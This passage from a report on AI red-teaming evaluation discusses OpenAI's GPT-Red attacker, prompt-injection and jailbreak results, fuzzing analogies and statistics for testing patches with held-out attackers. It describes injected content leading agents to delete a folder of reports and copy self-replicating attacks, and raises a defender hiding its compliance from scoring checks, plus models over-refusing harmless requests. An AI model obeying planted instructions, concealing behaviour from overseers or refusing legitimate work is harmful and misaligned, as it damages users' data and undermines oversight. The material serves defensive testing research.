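Most of the improvement on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which was before OpenAI used any of GPT-Red's predecessors, if the date in the announcement is right. On the harder set, the largest gain came later, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, when OpenAI was using stronger versions of the attacker. That timing fits the company's account, but each new model differed in many other ways. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks would isolate their effect, but OpenAI has not described such a version.

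### Attackers from outside the loop

The replayed competition attacks are the clearest test with a different attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, since its one apparent failure was a scoring error. But people had written these attacks to beat older models, and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. Gemini 2.5 did much better against stored attacks than against new ones. OpenAI's tests include one other set of human attacks, from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to get past a password check. GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.1 there too, but those attacks were also old.

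In the prompt-injection tests that Wallace and colleagues report, GPT-Red was the only attacker that could search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. None of the tests included a person or an unrelated system that could study GPT-5.6 and keep trying to attack it.

GPT-5.4's results suggest how such a test might turn out. The model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors and resisted 99.8% of the known connector attacks. But in the independent check described earlier, from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker got it to leak all its secrets within ten rounds. Guarding secrets is a different task from resisting instructions in an email, however, and GPT-5.6 is considerably more robust than GPT-5.4, so it might have resisted longer.

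Jailbreaks made up a smaller part of GPT-Red's training, and there is no sign that the large gains on prompt injections carried over to them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against attackers that used strategies from its internal red-teaming exercises and could adapt and escalate over a long conversation. The model did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still developing this test and treats the results as a rough guide, and it ran the test without the extra filters that protect the public product.

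One possible reason is that prompt injections have a general solution that jailbreaks lack. A model can learn to ignore all instructions from web pages, emails and other outside material. In several of the examples Wallace and colleagues print, GPT-5.6 does roughly this, writing in its reasoning that a tool's output contains instructions it shouldn't trust. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so the model has to judge the content of the request. If this explanation is right, training on GPT-Red's injections could help against unfamiliar injections but do little against jailbreaks. A simpler explanation is that GPT-Red practised jailbreaks less.

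### OpenAI's case for the method

OpenAI presents GPT-Red as one part of a larger effort, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. They plan to expand its training on all three.

They also point out that their tests are in some ways harsher than reality, because the tests leave out protections that surround the public product and give GPT-Red access to the target that a real attacker might not have. The company keeps GPT-Red private so that nobody else can use it, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking how varied or strong its attacks are.

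OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's general abilities and how often it refused legitimate requests, to check that the model hadn't only become more cautious. OpenAI reports in its announcement that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

Human testers and outside organisations also examined GPT-5.6 before its release, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the safeguards. OpenAI searched automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. It says it will keep running automated attacks while the model is in use, and will reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks people report. This work makes OpenAI less reliant on GPT-Red, but much of it concerns jailbreaks and the filters around the model, so it can't fill the gap in the prompt-injection tests.

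### A new goal finds a new kind of attack

In September 2026, OpenAI described a type of attack that shows how much a co-trained attacker depends on the goals people give it. A *self-replicating prompt injection* gets a model to carry out a task and copy the injection into its output, such as an email or a file. Another AI system that reads the copy could do the same, so the attack might spread like a computer worm.

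*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the first examples of these injections on 27 June, during work on GPT-5.6. The researchers had used goals like those in GPT-Red's normal training and added a requirement that the target repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. In the simplest case, an email caused an assistant to quote the whole message in its reply. In another, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.

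In these two cases, the attacker and the target were both based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, says that GPT-5.5 found a more complicated attack that led another copy of GPT-5.5 through a series of messages on the workplace chat service Slack. All of these attacks took place in simulations. As Cross points out, OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the injection, but none shows it spreading through a chain of agents.

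The attackers may have been able to write such injections all along. Under the usual goals, an attack that copied itself wouldn't get a higher reward than one that didn't, so training didn't encourage the attacker to produce it. A defender trained alongside it would then see few or no examples. More rounds of training or a larger population of defenders wouldn't necessarily change this, because the rewards would stay the same.

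OpenAI has now made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals and expects future models to resist it better. CBINEWS suggests the training could backfire by teaching models to carry out such attacks less visibly. No evidence supports that so far, and GPT-Red's reward for the defender depends on what the defender does with the injected instructions. But a defender that hid its compliance from the scoring system would still earn the reward, so the training's reliability depends on how well the checks detect successful attacks.

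## What does fuzzing show about testers that accumulate a corpus?

Software developers used automated attackers with a memory years before anyone built one to attack chatbots. Their technique is called *fuzzing*. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. If an input makes the program crash, the fuzzer has found a bug. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) traces fuzzing to 1990. Researchers have since measured how quickly a fuzzer runs out of new bugs, and security teams have recorded what happens when a developer fixes only the reported failure.

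### A memory of inputs that reached new code

Many popular fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, which means they track which parts of the program have run. Their memory is a *corpus*, a collection of saved inputs. The loop has four steps:

1. Pick an input from the corpus and change it at random.
2. Run the program on the new input and record which branches of the code it reaches.
3. If the program crashes, report a bug.
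4. If the input reached new code, add it to the corpus.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that this feedback takes the fuzzer gradually deeper into the code. Suppose a bug lies behind a four-byte password that the program checks one byte at a time. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at once needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the first input with a correct first byte, because that input reaches the second check. If each try changes one of the four bytes at random, each correct byte takes about 1,024 tries, so the password takes about 4,100.

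Unlike most of the attacker memories described earlier, the corpus accepts any input that does something new, even if the input doesn't succeed. The archives of attack prompts are the most similar, but a prompt there still has to beat the one already in its cell.

### The cost of one more bug

Rewarding new behaviour doesn't stop the search from slowing down. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much more a fuzzer finds with more computing power. They ran the coverage-guided fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

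Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time to find a fixed set of bugs from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But to find additional bugs in the same time, the number of machines had to grow exponentially with the number of extra bugs. In one of the paper's examples, each extra bug requires twice as many machines, so ten extra bugs require 1,024 times as many.

Their explanation starts from the number of bugs a simple random fuzzer should find in n inputs:

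expected bugs found = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where pᵢ is the chance that one input triggers bug i. Suppose three bugs have chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first. It has a 63% chance of having found the second and a 10% chance of having found the third. To bring the third up to 63%, it needs 100,000 inputs. The developer fixes the easy bugs first, so the fuzzer spends more and more of its time on rare ones.

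Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines in this study by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs, as if machines could cooperate without overhead, so a real cluster would do worse. Progress was also uneven. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage rose unexpectedly, and when they extended the run to three months they found a second phase of steady growth, so a search that has slowed down may speed up again.

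If prompts behave like fuzzing inputs, a red team that doubles its budget and finds nothing has learned little, since finding the next weakness might take ten times the budget. Replaying stored attacks takes little effort, but it mostly confirms that the developer has fixed the old weaknesses.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester whose discoveries have slowed would like to know the chance that the next input will show something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, invented a way to estimate it. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies their method to software:

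chance of something new ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs tried and f₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once. Suppose 1,000 inputs have taken 50 different paths through a program, and eight of those paths occurred only once. The estimate is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. To see why, remove one of the 1,000 inputs at random. Its path is new compared with the other 999 only if that path occurred once, which is true of eight inputs.

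Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, tried the estimate on a week-long run of AFL against libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 96 seconds | 15 minutes |

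AFL normally displays only the time since its last new path. That was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, which would wrongly suggest that discovery was speeding up. The fuzzer found no crashes all week. Because a new crash would count as new behaviour, the estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

A related formula estimates the total number of paths by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the estimate was about 6,370 paths. After a week, it was 5,408, and AFL had found 5,392, so the early estimate was probably about 18% too high.

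These figures cover only what AFL can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or weaker fuzzer makes a discovery. That excludes the held-out attackers a developer should worry about most. Lee and colleagues' REINFORCE attacker produced practically one prompt, so its estimated remaining risk would have been close to zero, yet the model patched against it remained vulnerable to their two-stage attacker.

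### How learning biases the estimate

The estimate assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the run. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it bases new inputs on earlier successful ones. Suppose it tries a million inputs, then saves one that opens a new part of the program. The next 1,000 inputs, all based on that one, reveal ten new paths, each seen once. The formula divides ten by all 1,001,000 inputs and gives about 1 in 100,000, although the recent rate of discovery is 1 in 100.

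Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. They found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing. An engineer who relies on these estimates may stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the intended level.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an error in the opposite direction. It arises when testers count individual pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one unusual input can reach many new pieces at once. In their invented example, the 100th input raises the number of pieces seen only once from four to 1,021, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one of these pieces. There are three, so the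 estimate becomes 3%. On eight real programs, this method cut the typical error to a fifth of what it had been.

The two errors won't generally cancel out, and an attacker that learns to write prompts could cause either one. If it has just discovered a productive strategy, estimates based on its old record will be too low for what it is about to find. If it has collapsed onto one strategy, the rare attacks from its early, more varied period will make it seem more inventive than it now is.

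### Different fuzzers find different bugs

The most direct way to find what one fuzzer misses is to run another. In *EnFuzz*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018) combined several fuzzers into an ensemble that shares useful inputs every two minutes. They tested it on 24 programs, giving the ensemble and each single fuzzer four processor cores for 24 hours. Averaged over ten runs, each single fuzzer found between 25 and 37 bugs, and the ensemble found 60. On a set of real projects, each single fuzzer found between 28 and 35 previously unknown bugs, and the ensemble also found 60.

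The fuzzers had different strengths. LibFuzzer found four bugs in the networking program OpenThread, where the other five fuzzers found none. In one version of the encryption library OpenSSL, AFL found five bugs and LibFuzzer found one.

Chen and colleagues also varied the members of the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Bugs found in the 24 programs |
|---|---|
| AFL and two close relatives, without sharing | 12 |
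| The same three, with sharing | 37 |
| The same three plus LibFuzzer, with sharing | 53 |
| AFL, one relative, LibFuzzer and Radamsa, with sharing | 60 |

Four copies of AFL that shared inputs found 34 bugs, and mixing in closely related fuzzers added only three. Adding LibFuzzer, which measures coverage differently, and Radamsa, which generates inputs differently, helped much more. Different fuzzers that didn't share inputs did worse than AFL alone. Some bugs lie behind two checks, and if one fuzzer can pass only the first and another only the second, neither reaches the bug until they exchange inputs.

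A long record of testing can be misleading. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already fuzzed the image library libpng continuously with several fuzzers, yet the ensemble found three more vulnerabilities in it within 24 hours.

This is a reason for red teams to combine attackers that work in different ways and let them share what they find. But once two attackers have shared a corpus, neither can serve as a held-out test of a patch made with that corpus.

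### The pesticide paradox

Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called the general worry the *pesticide paradox*, by which every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". He adds that test suites wear out because programmers learn from the bugs a suite reveals and stop making those mistakes. Better feedback therefore wears the suite out faster.

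The paradox can arise even when every repair is perfect. Suppose attacker A can find 80 bugs in a program and attacker B can find 50, including 20 that A can also find. If the developer completely fixes all 80 of A's bugs, A finds nothing and B still finds 30. A's discoveries have fallen by 100% and B's by 40%, so the transfer ratio is 0.4. A low ratio can therefore mean that the two attackers look in different places.

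Beizer accepts that the software gets better, but adds that developers then build more complicated software, which has new and subtler bugs. A release may pass the old test suite and still fail badly in use.

### Stopping the fuzzer and leaving the bug

A developer can also make a fuzzer find fewer bugs without fixing any. *Anti-fuzzing* techniques slow the program down when it receives malformed inputs, hide crashes, or add meaningless branches so that the fuzzer fills its corpus, which serves as its memory, with useless inputs. This last technique resembles gradient masking in image classifiers.

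It Will Never Work in Theory's *AntiFuzz* (2022) reviews a 2019 paper by Emre Güler and three colleagues, who added such measures to programs with known bugs. Four leading fuzzers found bugs in the unprotected versions, but they found none of those bugs with all the measures switched on, even though the bugs were still there.

Running more fuzzers wouldn't have exposed the problem, because all four depended on the same kinds of feedback, but someone who read the code could have found the bugs. A held-out attacker is therefore much less useful if it shares the training attacker's basic method.

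There is a case for anti-fuzzing, since making attacks harder is a normal aim in security, and the developer can keep an unprotected copy to fuzz privately. The review objects that outside researchers, who find and report many flaws, would lose the use of their fuzzers. Finding flaws would then be harder for them than for a determined attacker who is willing to remove the protection.

### Patches that block only the demonstrated attack

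Most developers try to fix the bugs they learn about, but a repair can be too narrow. Google's Project Zero team looks for evidence of this in *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch correct if it completely stops exploitation of the flaw and comprehensive if it covers every place where the flaw occurs. She often saw companies block only the route used in the example they had received, which is the software equivalent of overfitting to the attacker.

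For 2020, Stone counted only zero-days closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) gives a figure for the first half of 2022, and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) gives one for the full year.

| Period | Zero-days detected in use | Variants of earlier flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

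More than a fifth of the zero-days in 2022 were variants of ones that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021.

Some attackers were reusing experience. Between late 2018 and early 2020, a single group exploited four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine, using the same method each time and changing only small details of how it triggered the flaw. One of Microsoft's patches failed to stop even the example it was meant to address. After the fourth flaw, Microsoft had to patch another variant.

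Microsoft patched a Windows printing component by changing the form of the data an attacker had to send, but the program still copied memory without adequate checks. Project Zero reported a working attack on the patched version. A fuller repair four months later checked every copying operation, whatever message had triggered it.

A patched flaw can also return. Developers fixed a flaw in Apple's Safari browser in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers exploited it in 2022 (Stone, 2022). A saved test for the flaw could have caught its return, which is a good reason to keep a corpus even after it stops finding new bugs.

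The percentages are shares of detected zero-days, and nobody knows how many went undetected. They also leave out patched flaws that never produced an exploited variant, so they don't measure how often patches fail. A few cases are debatable, too. Stone doubts that attackers exploited one of the six flaws from 2020, and another was in Apple code related to Microsoft code that Microsoft had fixed years earlier, so Apple may not have known to check it.

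Stone's review of 2022 also reports that different attackers were increasingly using the same flaws, so a patch made in response to one attacker was more likely to stop another. In the example with attackers A and B, the bugs they can find would overlap more.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These more recent totals can't show whether patches have become more complete. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to help attackers find and exploit flaws faster in 2026, and to help defenders find and patch them first.

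The number of flaws closed is a poor measure of an AI system that writes patches, because the system, like a human programmer, can stop a crash by rejecting only the input that caused it. To show that a patch removed the root cause, testers have to try other routes to the same flaw. The available figures on zero-days don't show how often AI-written patches would pass such a test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

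A repair to ordinary code can be exact and local. In 2014, FreeType, a library that draws fonts, had a flaw that let an oversized image overflow its allotted memory. The developers added a size check, but it ran after the program had converted the image's dimensions to a smaller number format, which could turn a huge width into a small one. Attackers exploited this in 2020. The developers then moved the check a few lines earlier, so that it tested the original dimensions. This blocks every image above the limit, regardless of who made it or how they found the flaw.

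No one can repair a language model in the same way, because training adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once, and it changes the probability of a bad reply instead of ruling it out. Checking the repair is also harder, because a crashing input will usually crash the same program again, whereas many of the successful prompts in the AUTORISE experiment failed when the researchers sent them again.

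The difference can also favour language models, because training can generalise, while fixing one line of code doesn't correct a similar mistake elsewhere. For example, Gemini 2.5's resistance to random-token attacks extended to a tool its training hadn't covered.

Software testers also have the advantage of being able to measure coverage. If 40% of a program's branches have never run, they can see which ones. But a line can run a million times without receiving the input that triggers its bug. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Reachable Coverage* that no method can determine in general which code is reachable, so a tester may not know whether the last 5% can be reached. Still, two teams that fuzz the same program can agree on which branches they have covered.

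Prompts have no agreed equivalent of a branch. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of hand-picked risks and styles, so a full grid could still miss a style that nobody listed. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on the choice of categories. Suppose an attacker produces 1,000 attacks, all worded differently. If the developer sorts them into ten broad styles and each style appears many times, f₁ is zero and the estimated chance that the next attack is of a new kind is 0%. Counting every wording as its own kind instead makes f₁ 1,000 and the estimate 100%.

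## How can a tester tell a general fix from an overfitted one?

A tester can find out what a patch did by attacking the same patched target in several ways, changing one thing at a time, and comparing the results. Each of the language-model studies described so far ran only some of these tests.

### The protocol

1. Freeze the patched target, along with its filters and settings, and keep a frozen copy of the unpatched one. Run every attack below on both copies.
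2. Attack with the training attacker as it stands, with its memory kept.
3. Wipe the training attacker's memory and attack again. If its weights hold the memory, go back to the weights it had before training.
4. Wipe the memory again, then let the attacker rebuild it by practising on the patched target for as long as it once practised on the unpatched one. Then test it.
5. Attack with held-out attackers that differ from the training attacker in method, in the language model that writes the attacks, and in where their strategies come from.
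6. In every run, allow the same number of queries per goal and let the attacker adapt to the target's replies.
7. Measure how well the patched target does ordinary work and how often it refuses harmless requests.

The unpatched copy gives each attacker's starting rate. It also keeps the tester from crediting the patch with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway, such as AUTORISE's stored prompts that fail on a second try.

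Steps 3 and 4 measure different things. A freshly wiped attacker may fail only because it has had no time to learn, and rebuilding its memory gives it that time. The tester should use different goals for practice and for the test, so that the attacker can't just repeat prompts it has already found. The tester should also count practice queries separately, because they can far outnumber test queries.

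One useful held-out attacker just makes the plain request many times. It takes almost no effort to set up, and it has no style that a patch could be trained to recognise. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by another team, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%, with about as many tries but a different judge.

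Some of those requests were barely harmful, though. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and two where it clearly wouldn't. A patch that trained the model to refuse those two would lower the model's ASR without making it safer. Step 7 is meant to catch this, and its harmless requests should share the training attacker's habits, such as using a fictional frame.

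The test also needs a judge that the attacker didn't train with, since an attacker can learn its own judge's mistakes. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a language model judged the attacks during training, and separate detectors that the attacker hadn't trained with scored its attacks on unfamiliar goals.

### Choosing held-out attackers

The choice of attacks can greatly change the result. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that turns papers on jailbreaking into working code, in 28 minutes per attack on average. They ran 30 of these attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge throughout. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average, and half never worked. But one attack, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who picked ten of the 30 attacks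 at random would have a two-in-three chance of leaving out Mousetrap.

Old attacks can be especially misleading. Against GPT-5.1, TAP and another attack from late 2023 scored 0%, while two versions of an attack from October 2025 scored 94% and 90%. Newer attacks aren't always stronger, since another from 2025 also scored 0%. But an attack published after the developer froze the patch can't have influenced it. If a tester can add such an attack in half an hour, it is hard to justify relying on a collection from two years ago.

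A tester needs both attacks that try many variations and attacks that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because no single method was best on every model. On GPT-5.1, the first type succeeded 51% of the time on average and the second 27%. On GPT-4, the first succeeded 45% of the time and the second 72%.

The other two differences in step 5 matter because attackers can use the same attacks without sharing code. A held-out attacker that uses the same language model may stop finding new attacks at the same point, as AutoDAN-Turbo seemed to do with Llama-2-7B. Attackers can also develop similar attacks by practising on similar targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same developer tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

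A tester can also use human attackers instead of another program. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. For three weeks, 464 people tried to plant instructions in the emails, web pages and code that 13 models were reading. An attack succeeded only if it made the model do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the model's final answer. The organizers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't pick the one with the weakest reputation.

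The participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a few models, including the MetaSecAlign model described earlier, successes came faster after between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which a shorter test would have missed. This was possibly because someone had found a strategy they could reuse in other attacks.

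Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt an attack that succeeded on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate the transfer but wouldn't explain why it was so much stronger in one direction.

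Human attacks show the same pattern as the bandits and archives described earlier. Stored attacks developed against weak models are a poor test of a strong one, whoever wrote them. This is another reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6's perfect score on old competition attacks.

### What the results would mean

In this table, "low" means that an attacker succeeds far less often on the patched copy than on the unpatched copy. The first three columns are for the training attacker.

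| Memory kept | Memory wiped | Memory rebuilt | Held-out attackers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | A general fix, if the target still answers harmless requests |
| Low | High | High | Low or high | Old successes were holding the attacker back, and the patch blocks little else |
| Low | Low | High | Low or high | The patch blocks the attacker's usual approaches, but it can learn others |
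| Low | Low | Low | High | The patch overfits to the attacker |
| High | Low | Low | Low or high | The memory still contains attacks that work |

The rebuilt memory matters because a new search can succeed even when the stored prompts almost all fail, as happened with Samvelyan and colleagues' patched Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker without wiping its memory, so its failure could fit any of the first four rows.

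A more charitable reading of the fourth row is that the held-out attackers may be exploiting a different weakness, as in the pesticide paradox. To check, the tester can reframe the training attacker's old prompts, as suggested earlier for image-style shortcuts in language models. If the reframed prompts work, the original weakness is still there.

When every attacker fails, the strength of the evidence depends on how well their attacks distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to measure this. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail if the target is safe than if it is unsafe (90% against 10%), so a failure is strong evidence of safety. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of the safe models, failure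 is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe target (15% against 10%). Five independent failures would give a combined ratio of about 7.6, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

To estimate these rates, Kaur recommends running the attack on a model known to have the weakness, and notes that developers almost never report the result. When testing a patch, the tester can use the unpatched copy as this model. The tester could also make a deliberately bad patch by training another copy on attacks that all use one strategy. If the held-out attackers do no better than the training attacker against that copy, they are too weak, or too similar to the training attacker, to detect overfitting.

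### How many attempts it takes

Suppose the tester wants to tell an ASR of 5% from one of 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent attempts needed on each copy of the target is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430. Medical researchers plan trials the same way. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the same two rates for repeat operations on broken ankles and gets 433 patients per group.

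| Rates to tell apart | Independent attempts on each copy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 3% (attacker A in the invented example) | About 10 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 50% and 45% (attacker B in the invented example) | About 1,560 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,670 |

A test that easily confirms a fall in the training attacker's success rate can thus be far too small to show whether a held-out attacker's rate changed. Many standard tests are this small. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, even with a more lenient, one-sided significance test.

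If 430 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

Testers usually need fewer attempts when they use the same goals on both copies, because a goal that is hard on one copy tends to be hard on the other. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, can simulate how large the reduction is.

### Why attempts from one library count for less

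These numbers hold only if each attempt is independent. Attempts from one strategy library aren't independent, because prompts that use the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together. A patch that blocks role play, for example, will probably block most of the library's role-play prompts at once.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

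where m is the average number of attempts per strategy and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. At ρ = 0, attempts that share a strategy are no more alike than any others. At ρ = 1, they all succeed or all fail, and, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, each group then counts as a single observation.

Suppose a tester makes 440 attempts with a library of 20 strategies, 22 attempts for each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 7.3, so the 440 attempts are equivalent to about 60 independent ones. The chance of telling 5% from 10% falls from 80% to about 18%. The tester needs more strategies, because more attempts with the same 20 wouldn't help much: the effective number of attempts can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67.

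The competition had the same problem despite its hundreds of participants. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks are closer to one discovery than to 63 separate ones.

The strategies in a library aren't independent either, because they all grew out of the same run, and an early lucky success can shape everything after it. Under Kaur's rule, an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different random seed or operator and "no shared state". For an attacker with memory, the tester has to wipe and rebuild the memory several times and compare the results of whole runs, because the tester learns more about the attacker from five runs of 100 attempts than from one run of 500.

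Readers can rarely make these corrections from published reports. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harmful-response rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none reported with the information needed to adjust for similar attempts.

### When the attacker changes along with the target

A fix in one version of a model may not last into the next, so testers have to repeat the tests. This is hard to do cleanly, as a comparison of three Anthropic models shows. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests. TAP searched for a successful wording, while another method, PAP, used persuasion techniques to reword each request once, without feedback from the target. An attack counted as successful if at least four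 of five judge models agreed.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both methods | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| ASR, TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| ASR, PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| ASR among replies, TAP | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| ASR among replies, PAP | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then declined overall in Fable 5.1. However, Fable 5.1 resisted TAP better on child-safety requests, where the attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

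But Franco tested Fable 5.1 later than the other two, with a newer language model writing the attacks. Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain everything, because it should have raised all the rates by similar amounts. This is only partly convincing, because PAP gets a single try and so depends heavily on how persuasively the attacker writes. A better writer could improve PAP much more than TAP. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 as well would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so. Results from before and after an attacker upgrade are comparable only if the tester also runs the new attacker on the old target.

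A model can get a low score by not replying or by resisting the attack in its reply, and the bottom half of the table separates the two. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts. When it did reply, TAP succeeded against it almost as often as against Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from not replying. Against PAP, Fable 5 kept its advantage even when it replied.

Silence is a good defense against a harmful request, and the models may have answered different requests, so the rates among replies aren't a better measure of safety. To tell whether Fable 5 is careful or overcautious, a tester would need to know whether it also stayed silent on harmless questions, but Franco sent only harmful ones.

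### How a held-out attacker wears out

A held-out attacker can lose its value even if the developer never trains on its attacks. Suppose a developer tries 20 patches, and the held-out attacker's true success rate against each is 10%. The developer tests each patch with 100 independent attempts and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate. On average, the chosen patch's measured rate will be about 5%, purely by luck.

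Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, demonstrated the effect on random data. They created 10,000 examples for training and held out another 10,000. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. A simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and built a classifier from them, which scored over 63% on the held-out examples. The analyst had already used those examples to choose the attributes, so they could no longer give a fair test.

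The safest remedy is to collect new held-out data after every decision, but this is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, in which the analyst checks results against the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. If the training and held-out results are close, the program returns only the training result. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the held-out result with some noise added. The analyst learns very little about the held-out data from each answer, and so can safely use it to check many more ideas.

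A red team could apply the same principle by having one group run the held-out attacker. That group would tell the people making the patch only whether the attacker's success rate had fallen about as much as the training attacker's, and would never show them the attacks. The mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply, because it assumes a fixed set of independent examples, and an adaptive attacker's examples are neither fixed nor independent.

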